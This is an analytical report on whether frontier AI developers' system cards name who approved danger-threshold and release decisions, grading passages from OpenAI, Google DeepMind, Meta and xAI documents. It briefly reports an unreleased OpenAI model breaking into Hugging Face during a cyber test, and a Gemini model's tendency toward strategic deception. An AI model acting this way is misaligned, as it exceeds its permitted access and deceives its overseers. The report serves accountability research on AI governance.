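In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. That August, OpenAI said its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and announced a rewritten one, which it does not appear to have published.

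Version 2 probably still applied on 1 September, because when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical that day, it defined the cybersecurity threshold in almost the same words. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Version 2 is therefore the right text to compare with the Astra statements and the best available guide to later ones, though OpenAI may have adopted newer rules internally before publishing them.

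According to Constantin, OpenAI now requires monitoring that samples every token during reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to computing costs. It had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

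Someone therefore misjudged an unreleased model's abilities. Version 2 can cover a model during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, and the SAG settles unclear cases. If OpenAI said publicly whether the SAG ever considered this model, readers could tell whether the process failed or never started. A system card is a poor place to say so, because OpenAI writes cards for models it releases.

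OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra apparently reached Critical first. This isn't clearly a breach, since an expectation is weaker than a commitment. It did leave OpenAI handling its first Critical model under a framework that details safeguards only for High models.

The staff who prepare the evidence may also have changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Version 2 doesn't require any particular team to write Capabilities Reports, so even if the Financial Times was right, disbanding the team would not have broken the written rules.

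### What OpenAI promises to publish

OpenAI commits to publishing certain information about "major deployments", a term it doesn't define. This covers the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each tracked category, its reasoning for the deployment decision, and any other context about the model's development or capabilities that was decisive. If the model is over the High threshold, OpenAI will also publish information about the safeguards. It may summarize or redact any of this where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property.

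The SAG's part in the decision is covered under a different heading, internal transparency. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, along with its decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive material.

| Information | Where version 2 puts it |
|---|---|
| Test scope and results | Published |
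| Reasoning for the deployment decision | Published |
| Safeguards for a model over High | Published |
| Reports to the SAG | Recorded internally |
| The SAG's decision and reasoning | Recorded internally; employees can request a summary of its recommendation |
| Whether the CEO or a designate decided | No specific promise |
| Whether the SSC reviewed the decision | No specific promise |

OpenAI has promised to tell the public why it judged the release of a major model acceptable, and it can do so without identifying whose reasons they were. A card that never mentions the SAG may therefore not breach any commitment. OpenAI would break its promise if it released a major model without giving those reasons.

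The internal record covers what the SAG decided and why, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to recording why Leadership rejected a recommendation. A record would matter most in such a disagreement. The SSC could demand an explanation, but only if it knew about the disagreement.

OpenAI already summarizes the SAG's recommendation when an employee asks. Publishing one sentence of that summary in each system card would take very little effort and would replace "we determined" with a claim about a particular body.

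### The Frontier Governance Framework and the Irish board

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework, explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law. It is broader in some respects because it also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and includes harms as small as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its top tier for cyberattacks uses the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold.

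The main addition is a split of legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the Californian law in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for compliance with the EU's code of practice. Its directors exercise "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes.

Two sets of directors have an oversight role in a European release. OpenAI doesn't specify in the document whether the Irish board can delay or refuse a launch in the EU, or whether it sees the SAG's recommendation. For details of deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix, which gives the decision to the CEO or a designate and doesn't mention the Irish company. Most likely, one person still decides for the whole world and the Irish directors oversee the European side.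 No published rule would require OpenAI to disclose an objection from them.

The document also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is closer to a proper sign-off record than anything in the Preparedness Framework. However, the justification is "informed by recommendations from" the SAG and outside experts, "as available and appropriate". If that qualifier covers the SAG as well as the experts, it is looser than version 2, where the SAG reviews every deployment in scope. A model with acceptable risks "may be approved", but the document does not specify who approves it.

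The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and Leadership decides on them. OpenAI's CEO can therefore change the thresholds that constrain the CEO's own release decisions, subject to the board's general power to reverse decisions. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the Frontier Governance Framework. Material changes go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

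### The GPT-5.6 card

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, made up of Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, in July 2026. The Preparedness Framework section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, begins by stating that "we have determined" that all three models are High in biology and chemistry, High in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement. This is a grade 1 statement on the scale from 0 to 4.

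The biology finding shows how much judgement the "we" can cover. OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold, and the best GPT-5.6 model beat the indicative score on three:

| Test | Indicative score | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.5% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 84.1% |
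| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |

OpenAI warned that two of the three passes came from tests that may be saturated, meaning they are too easy to distinguish between strong models. The 84.1% figure also includes refusals, which were scored as correct answers. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the models as High as a precaution, and that laboratory studies might still change this conclusion. This reading seems sensible and cautious, but someone could have argued for the opposite one, and a reader can't tell whether anyone on the SAG did.

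GPT-5.6 Sol fell short on all three tests for Critical in biology. It scored 7.6% against an indicative 30% on one and 13.7% against 90% on another. On the third, which involves predicting whether altered virus shells will package properly, it scored 0.529 against an indicative 0.600, which OpenAI describes as preliminary. If OpenAI had set that indicative score at 0.5, Sol would have passed this test, and so would its predecessor GPT-5.5, which scored 0.528. The SAG reviews and approves the threat models, but according to the card, the indicative scores came from expert surveys and OpenAI's "own subject-matter experts", or from internal and external guidance.

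OpenAI writes that it tailored the safeguards to each model while "requiring each safeguard package to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". This statement uses the framework's test for step 5. It also gets grade 1, because it attributes the requirement to "we" and does not identify who judged that the company had met it.

The card gives the least information about who made the release decision. OpenAI explains that it favours broad access because GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders gain from using it early. The framework promises this kind of reasoning for deployment decisions, but the passage doesn't mention anyone deciding, so it gets grade 0. The card does fairly well against OpenAI's promise but badly as a sign-off statement, which is to be expected when a company has promised only its reasons.

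### Who decided on Astra

OpenAI published its account of Astra in stages over four weeks. The first post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), appeared on 7 August. In it, OpenAI said that test results and expert assessments had "led us to conclude last night" that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

Companies rarely publish the date of a determination, but this post gives it as the evening of 6 August. The post includes much of what grade 4 requires, such as the date, the kind of evidence and several conditions on further work. It is still only grade 1 because the scale puts the identity of the decision-maker first, and the post identifies the decision-maker only as "us", under the byline "OpenAI". The date does make the claim easier to check than most grade 1 statements, since an investigator could ask for whatever the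 SAG received or wrote that evening.

The tests had run only "over the past few days", so the decision was quick. OpenAI may have used the framework's fast track for urgent cases, in which the SAG handles a report quickly and its chair coordinates with Leadership. Executives may instead have reached the conclusion themselves and told the SAG afterward, which the framework also allows.

Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the internal Astra work that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and then continued smaller-scale work. On 28 August it restarted a large reinforcement-learning run, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical.

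Whether this amounted to the required halt depends on two questions. The first is whether "cannot rule out" already counts as Critical. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which suggests that the rule applied from 6 August. The second is whether the controls it announced the next day were the "specified" safeguards. If they were, work that met them could properly continue. Both readings are defensible, and under version 2 the CEO or a designate would make the final decision on them, with advice from the SAG. OpenAI hasn't published who interpreted the rule or how.

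OpenAI's post of 1 September gave both the threshold determination and a judgement on the safeguards. The evidence on capability is substantial. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, and in expert-led trials it turned previously unknown flaws into a full compromise of a hardened browser. The company wrote that "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release. Version 2 requires the SAG to make this finding before recommending deployment. OpenAI could have written "the SAG found" without revealing anything an attacker could use.

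OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, opens with "Today, we are releasing GPT-6 Astra" and states as fact that the model meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with nearly the same text. Its section on internal deployment adds that, soon after the Hugging Face incident, "we determined that Astra might reach the Critical level". These passages earn grade 1 at best. The SAG's review would most naturally appear in a card's discussion of the Preparedness Framework, and a sentence there crediting the group with the finding would raise the threshold grade to 3.

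None of the three posts mentions the SAG, the chief executive or the SSC. This was the first model OpenAI had designated at its highest level of danger, and OpenAI released it two days after that designation. The release was an especially good opportunity to show the process working. OpenAI had promised only to give its reasons, and it did so in some detail, but outsiders have to take on trust the most consequential release decision under the framework.

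OpenAI has also added two appendices to the Astra card since publication, one on 22 September for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and one on 29 September for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Always-on agents are arguably a significant change in how people use the model, and under version 2 such a change can require new reports to the SAG. A sign-off dated 3 September couldn't cover these later releases. The card's change log dates every edit, so OpenAI could easily add who approved each new release and when.

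### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did not release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its November post on managing frontier risk cites Astra as an example of a model the company holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". This is grade 1 for a decision not to release.

The sentence could describe several sequences of events. The SAG may have found the safeguards insufficient and the CEO may have accepted its advice, in which case the process worked as written. The CEO may have acted before the SAG finished. Or the board may have reversed a decision to launch, which would be striking because outsiders otherwise know of that power only from an appendix. In each case, the public would learn something different about how effective OpenAI's internal checks are.

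Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to explain any of this, because its disclosure promise covers major deployments, and a model that stays inside the company isn't one. The same gap appeared at Anthropic, where the public learned of the unreleased "Model 2" from a Risk Report. OpenAI publishes no regular equivalent under its framework, so its disclosures about models it holds back are voluntary. Companies have a commercial reason to publicize their restraint, which makes it odder that OpenAI didn't say who made the decision.

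In the same post, OpenAI describes a newer arrangement, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. Version 2 has no general gate between research and internal use, so this looks like an improvement. But OpenAI writes that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which is weaker than version 2, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope.

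The charitable explanation is that the sentence also covers many small determinations during research, which never had to go to the SAG. The wording could also be an early sign that the rewritten framework will make the group's review optional. The new text should make clear which is right, and the verbs describing the SAG's role would be a good place to start a comparison with version 2.

### The tally

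The grades below cover passages about GPT-5.6 and the Astra models published between July and November 2026. A dash means the passages don't address that decision.

| Publication | Date | Threshold | Safeguards | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 system card | 9 July | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Post on critical cyber capabilities | 7 August | 1 | – | – |
| Path to Astra | 1 September | 1 | 1 | – |
| Safety overview of Astra | 3 September | 0 | – | 1 |
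| GPT-6 Astra system card | 3 September | 1 | – | 1 |
| Post on managing frontier risk | 18 November | – | 2 | 1 |

Of the twelve grades, nine are 1, two are 0, one is 2 and none is 3. The passage graded 2 is the general sentence about what the SAG "may" review, which doesn't concern any particular model. All the passages leave open whether OpenAI followed version 2, and none contradicts it.

The tally is a small sample from a turbulent five months. It omits the cards for earlier models released under version 2, such as o3 and GPT-5, so it can't show whether OpenAI used to credit the SAG more often. It also omits GPT-6 Cyber, a newer release that OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 5 November. OpenAI's passages are less specific than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card, which named the two officers who made the determination, but Anthropic's later statements are no more specific than OpenAI's.

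## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic and OpenAI name the officers who decide, so an outsider knows which titles to look for in their system cards. Google DeepMind requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. Its reports on individual models contain much more about the tests than about the people who judged the results. Meta and xAI also attribute their judgements to "we". Microsoft and Amazon have no grades below because no primary document from either company was found. The missing grades are not evidence of how they decide.

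### Google's "appropriate governance function"

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026. It has two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which is new in version 3.1, is lower and concerns harm that is significant but not severe. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models. The process works as follows:

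1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to each level. A later version gets this full assessment only if its abilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.
2. Each CCL has an "alert threshold" set slightly below it. When a model crosses one, staff analyse the risk, consult experts inside and outside the company as needed, and plan a response.
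3. If a model has reached a level, staff add safeguards and assess the risk that remains. For a CCL they also write a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.
4. The appropriate governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and only then can Google release the model externally. For the research and misalignment levels, the same rule covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

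Google's framework doesn't assign the first step to any person or body, and uses only "we". That step determines whether a model must go to the governance function for the only formal approval in the process, because a model below every level counts as an acceptable risk without further review. Google presumably has ordinary launch approvals for such models, but they are not part of this framework.

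The governance function can also waive the full assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. It then accepts the remaining risk even if the model has reached a level.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a one-paragraph section on governance. It describes the company's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and its responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". It also mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. All of this may be true, but Google doesn't publish how responsibilities are allocated. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called this section "thin" and criticized the framework's reliance on internal judgement.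 Google was among the first three companies to adopt such a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three policies it compared all expressed an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties, but version 3.1 doesn't mention the board.

The lack of a named decider matters most where Google's framework allows discretion. Google may count weaker safeguards on a rival's equally capable model in its own model's favour. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule on board approval for such arguments or OpenAI's rule on public acknowledgement. It can also accept weaker protection of a model's weights if "we assess" that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

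### The Gemini 3 Pro report

Google's clearest sign-off statement is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). In the last sentence before the appendices, Google states that the launch decision was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes". This earns a 2 on the scale from 0 to 4. The 2 is a strong one because Google claims that this particular model was approved, but the approval could have come from a safety council, a product committee or the chief executive. Google does not name any internal council as having reviewed the model.

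Google does not identify who approved the model's launch, but it does name other bodies in the same report. It ran a study with 610 participants to test whether the model could manipulate people, and says the study was approved by its Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, a Google DeepMind body whose members and chair are outside academics. It also says its cybersecurity team checked outside testers' results against its own.

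The threshold determination also gets grade 2. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any CCL. It says that in cybersecurity, experts review the test results and decide whether the model has reached the level. It calls the decision on biological and other weapons "holistic" and "expert-led". Google doesn't say who these experts are or whether anyone above them has to agree.

Google had to make some difficult judgements about Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts counted them because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google found that the model was still below the critical capability level (CCL) because it completed none of the 13 simulated attacks in a newer,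 harder test. Google called these results preliminary. I think its report should include the role of the person who decided they were good enough for a launch.

The biology finding depended on a change in Google's framework. Google initially could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CCL for weapons of mass destruction, but later concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then scored higher than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting, yet it fell below even the alert threshold. By then Google was using version 3.0 of the framework, which it describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. The new calibration may well be right, and Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. But because the revised framework gave a newer model a lower alert status than its predecessor, readers have good reason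 to ask who approved the finding.

Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google's experts concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. Neither group is named, and Google's experts settled this disagreement about emphasis.

### Gemini 4 Argon

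Google introduced its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, Google at first limited the model to trusted cyber defenders because of its hacking ability, and planned to extend it to paying customers before a wider release.

Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report. In the executive summary he quotes, Google wrote that it had evaluated the model "as outlined in the Framework" and could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model was "approaching several significant capability thresholds". These were the CCL for cyberattacks, the biological part of the CCL for weapons, and a TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to undermine human oversight. The passage gets grade 2 for the threshold determination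 because it refers to a process but not to a body.

The word "approaching" is ambiguous. Under version 3.1, a model that is close to a CCL needs analysis and a response plan. A model that has reached one also needs a safety case, and the governance function must accept the remaining risk before external release. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had explained that when it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies matching safeguards. "Cannot rule out approaching" could be a loose way of saying the same thing, or it could mean something weaker. The full report may settle this in its assessments of each risk, but Mowshowitz found its table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

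If Google treated Argon as having reached these levels, it needed more than one approval. The governance function had to accept the risk of giving the model to cyber defenders or apply the exception for low-risk releases. The wider release carried more risk and needed a new judgement. The stealth threshold could have required another approval for Google's internal use of Argon, since its engineers were already using the model to debug and to move large amounts of code. It is unclear whether any of that work counted as high-risk, but somebody at Google should have considered it.

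On safeguards, Google wrote that "we've implemented mitigations" to keep the model safe to use, which is grade 1. On the release itself, Google wrote in the model card that the results from red-teamers (testers who try to make the model misbehave) met "required launch thresholds". This is a grade 0 statement that doesn't identify who set those thresholds or who checked them. In the launch post passage quoted by The Indian Express, Google wrote "we gradually expand access", which is grade 1 because it identifies the company as the decider.

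The headings for the first 92 pages of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) cover threat models, tests, safeguards and conclusions for each risk, but none mentions a release decision. An approval might still appear somewhere in the report, as one did at the end of the Gemini 3 Pro report.

Mowshowitz observes that developers increasingly run a variety of tests and then make a holistic judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely where the people in charge only want to look safe. Relying on judgement makes it matter more that the people who signed off aren't named, as it did with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

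### When the framework result sits apart from the card

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page directs readers to safety reports for the full results and to model cards for summaries. Google apparently hasn't committed to this practice, since the disclosure section of version 3.1 covers sharing information with governments and other organisations but contains no commitment to publish a report on each model.

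A separate report gives Google space for its evidence, since 217 pages could hardly have fitted into a short card for customers. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement. A separate report could also come out before the card, as soon as Google's experts reach a finding, much as OpenAI published its Critical determination on Astra before the release. Google's report on Argon, however, is dated October, after the first outside users got access on 30 September.

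Splitting this information across documents also makes sign-offs easier to miss. Someone who read only the Argon card would score the release decision 0, while someone who also read the launch post would score it 1. The fair method is to grade everything the developer published about the model as one set and record where each passage came from.

Dates are also harder to compare. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives only the month, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a single "published or updated" date for each card, which is 13 October for Argon. If Google revises a card, readers can no longer tell from that date what the company had told the public when the model launched. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card solves this problem with little effort.

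Cards for smaller updates can depend on other cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and more on the model's limitations, though it does mention that Google had recently strengthened its frontier safeguards. Google dates the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026, roughly one a month. When such models share the same underlying training run, version 3.1 lets staff skip the full assessment unless abilities have risen materially. The decision to skip it is also a threshold determination, and the update's card is probably the only place the public could learn who made it.

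### When the framework names no decider

Google's framework assigns the decision to an appropriate governance function without naming anyone, so a statement from Google about who approved a model could hardly contradict it. If Google wrote that a head of product had approved Argon, it could say that the head of product was the appropriate governance function. The same statement from OpenAI would be evidence of a breach unless the chief executive had designated that person. A company that names nobody in its framework therefore avoids this kind of check, intentionally or not.

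Google must accept the remaining risk before external release, and a model at a CCL must also have a safety case by then. If a card gave the dates of the approval and the safety case, readers could check both requirements without knowing who gave the approval. For developers like Google, I'd therefore value a date almost as much as the approver's name.

Cards can also show who usually makes the decision when the framework doesn't. If Google named the same council in three consecutive reports, readers would reasonably treat it as the usual decider and would notice if a fourth report named someone else. Google would be free to make that change, but it would have to explain it or leave readers unsure of the reason.

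Google has fair reasons to write "the appropriate governance function" in a framework that applies to every model. Large companies reorganise often, so a policy that names a council can be out of date within a year, and different models may properly go to different bodies. These reasons don't apply to a report on one model, because by then Google knows which function was appropriate.

### Meta and xAI

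Meta's post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (8 April 2026) announced an updated framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and a safety report on Muse Spark, the company's new large language model. The framework covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence that "informed our launch decision", a grade 1 statement. In its sentence on the remaining risk, "our preparedness results" "assess" the model's use in the Meta AI assistant as acceptably safe. This sentence gets grade 0 because it attributes to test results a judgment that someone at Meta must have made.

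Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta wrote that, "consistent with our Framework", it had defined, implemented and validated safeguards that brought the risk down to "moderate or lower", and "we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1". The release decision gets grade 1. The threshold finding gets 0 because it is a bare conclusion. The safeguards passage gets 2 for its reference to the framework. This shows a weakness of the scale, since those four words raise the grade without giving any information about who decided.

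The word "therefore" makes the release sound automatic. Perhaps Meta's rule is that a model at "moderate or lower" may be released, in which case the decision was that the safeguards were good enough. The report lists two teams as its authors, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and one for security, and names a researcher for correspondence. These teams may not be the "we" who released the model, since writing a report doesn't imply the authority to launch. Similarly, the two names in the byline of Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) are not evidence of who approved the model.

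xAI gives less to grade. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, explains that the company tested the model for malicious use and loss of control. It also assessed dangerous abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation "in accordance with" its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. This describes testing and contains no decision about a threshold or a release, so it has no grade. The model can run as a single agent or as several working together, and a useful sign-off would make clear whether the approval covered both.

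### The tally

Of the eleven grades for the passages discussed above, four are 2s, five are 1s, two are 0s and none is a 3. The passages from Meta and xAI don't establish who is responsible under their frameworks, so the table leaves that open. Both companies have since released newer models, and the documents for those could be better or worse.

| Developer and document | Decider required by the framework | Decider named | Grade |
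|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 | Not established for version 3.0 | None; "Google's internal decision making processes" | Threshold 2, safeguards 1, release 2 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon documents, September and October 2026 | "The appropriate governance function" for the remaining risk; nobody for thresholds | None; "we" | Threshold 2, safeguards 1, release 1 |
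| Meta, Muse Spark report, April 2026 | Not established | None; "our launch decision" | Safeguards 0, release 1 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 report, July 2026 | Not established | None; "we" | Threshold 0, safeguards 2, release 1 |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 card, introduction, April 2026 | Not established | None | No decision to grade |

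## How often system cards say who decided

Only one of the 28 grades in the three preceding sections went to a statement that names the people who decided. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic credited the decision to its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive. The table adds up each developer's grades on the scale from 0, for a conclusion alone, to 4, for a named decider with a date, the evidence and any dissent.

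| Developer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All four | 4 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 28 |

This small, hand-read sample covers 15 documents or groups of documents, mostly about flagship models, and a few events account for a large share of it. Seven of OpenAI's 12 grades concern a single model, GPT-6 Astra. xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have no grades. The percentages below therefore describe these documents and are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

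Seventeen of the 28 grades are 1, which usually means the company wrote "we". Eight grades are for release decisions, and none of those is above 2. The Opus 4.5 statement is not among the eight because it is about the threshold determination.

Companies whose frameworks name a decider rarely name that person when they report a decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all specify who decides. Meta's framework lets its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk approve a model for deployment, according to the grading sheets in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. These three companies account for 22 of the grades, and only the Opus 4.5 statement names the officers its framework required. Google DeepMind's framework used to be more specific. Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0 named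 three internal councils, which Google replaced in version 3.0 with the "appropriate governance function". Google wrote its Gemini 3 Pro report under version 3.0.

### The direction over time

Three of the four grades from 2025 are 2 or higher, compared with four of the 24 from 2026. Some of the drop comes from adding OpenAI and Meta, which have no 2025 grades and mostly write "we". The 2025 grades also come from just two documents, the Opus 4.5 card and Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro.

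Comparing each company with itself over time is fairer. Anthropic's grades went from a 3 to three 1s and a 2. Google's release grade fell from 2 to 1, while its threshold grade stayed at 2. Meta's grades rose slightly between April and July 2026, but only because a passing reference to its framework raised one of them.

OpenAI's score may have declined too. The Future of Life Institute reports that, in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI described compiling its test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviewed the evidence and concluded that GPT-5-Thinking had reached the High threshold. If OpenAI put it that way, the statement would score a 3. Eleven months later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote "we have determined". The GPT-5 card isn't in the table because the Institute's account is second-hand and mixes the card's contents with the framework's procedure.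 The difference could as easily be due to a new template as to a new procedure.

### How the count shifts

With so few documents, the result depends mostly on what is counted:

| Unit | Naming the decider | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every grade in the combined table | 1 of 28 | 4% |
| Only grades for passages in system cards | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| System cards, each counted once | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| The same, with the GPT-5 card added | 2 of 5 | 40% |

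The four cards are for Opus 4.5, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. A critic could accurately quote the 4% figure, and a company spokesperson the 40% figure.

Zhu (2026) faced a similar problem in *Silent Revision* when measuring how often developers change their safety frameworks without telling readers. Splitting one commitment into three mechanically raises the rate, so Zhu also calculated it by section and published strict and lenient versions. In this report, the strict rate (grade 3 or higher) is 1 in 28, and the lenient rate (grade 2 or higher) is 7 in 28.

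Leaving out separate framework and risk reports removes Google and Meta from the count, because their grades come mainly from such reports. Counting only cards is also difficult. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for better system cards from staff at the software company Red Hat, notes that the cards have no standard structure. Meta has published 22 about the AI systems behind Facebook and Instagram, including those that rank feeds and search results. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, which the paper treats as equivalent to system cards. Collecting every document titled "system card" would therefore include Meta's, which probably have no danger threshold to report on, and miss Microsoft's.

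A keyword search can cover hundreds of cards in an afternoon, but it returns irrelevant sentences and misses relevant ones. A search for "approved" in the Gemini 3 Pro report would find Google's sentence about the launch decision, but also one about an ethics committee approving a study of manipulation. A search for "CEO" would miss a decision credited to "leadership". Searching for a committee's name can't distinguish a grade 2 from a grade 3, because the two may differ only in the tense of a verb.

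Full reading avoids these errors but takes far longer, since a safety report can run to hundreds of pages. Several grades in the combined table are based on only one part of a long document, such as section 2.1.2 of the Opus 5 card. Each grade reflects the most informative passage found, so further reading could raise these grades but not lower them. A reasonable compromise for a larger study would be to search for a long list of terms, read the text around each hit, and read a random subset of cards in full to estimate how many statements the search missed.

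### What outside assessments have scored

No published study appears to have counted sign-off statements in system cards. The closest work is Zhu's study, the previously mentioned assessments by Stelling and colleagues and by the Future of Life Institute, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an index of company transparency by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025).

| Assessment | What it covers | Who scored | Scale | Result |
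|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria | Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit | 0% to 100% | Median of 20% for risk governance, from 7% (Cohere) to 49% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute | Frameworks and conduct of nine companies on 37 indicators | Seven outside experts | F to A+ | For safety frameworks, from F (DeepSeek, Mistral) to B- (Anthropic) |
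| Wan and colleagues | Disclosures by 13 companies on 100 indicators | Mostly university researchers | 0 to 100 | Average of 41, from 14 (xAI, Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) |
| Zhu | 710 commitments traced through framework revisions | One researcher, with an AI model | Announced, partially announced or silent | Companies' own accounts did not fully identify 64% of material changes |

Stelling and colleagues and Zhu scored only what companies promise in their frameworks. Both left out system cards on purpose.

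A good score for promises doesn't seem to predict an informative card. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, the highest of the 12 companies, but none of its 12 graded passages in the combined table states that the committee judged a particular model. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, the third-lowest result, but half of its passages earned a 2, compared with one in 12 of OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because a passage needs only a general reference to a process to earn a 2.

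SaferAI's scores have two other limits. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance with 38%. The top score went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

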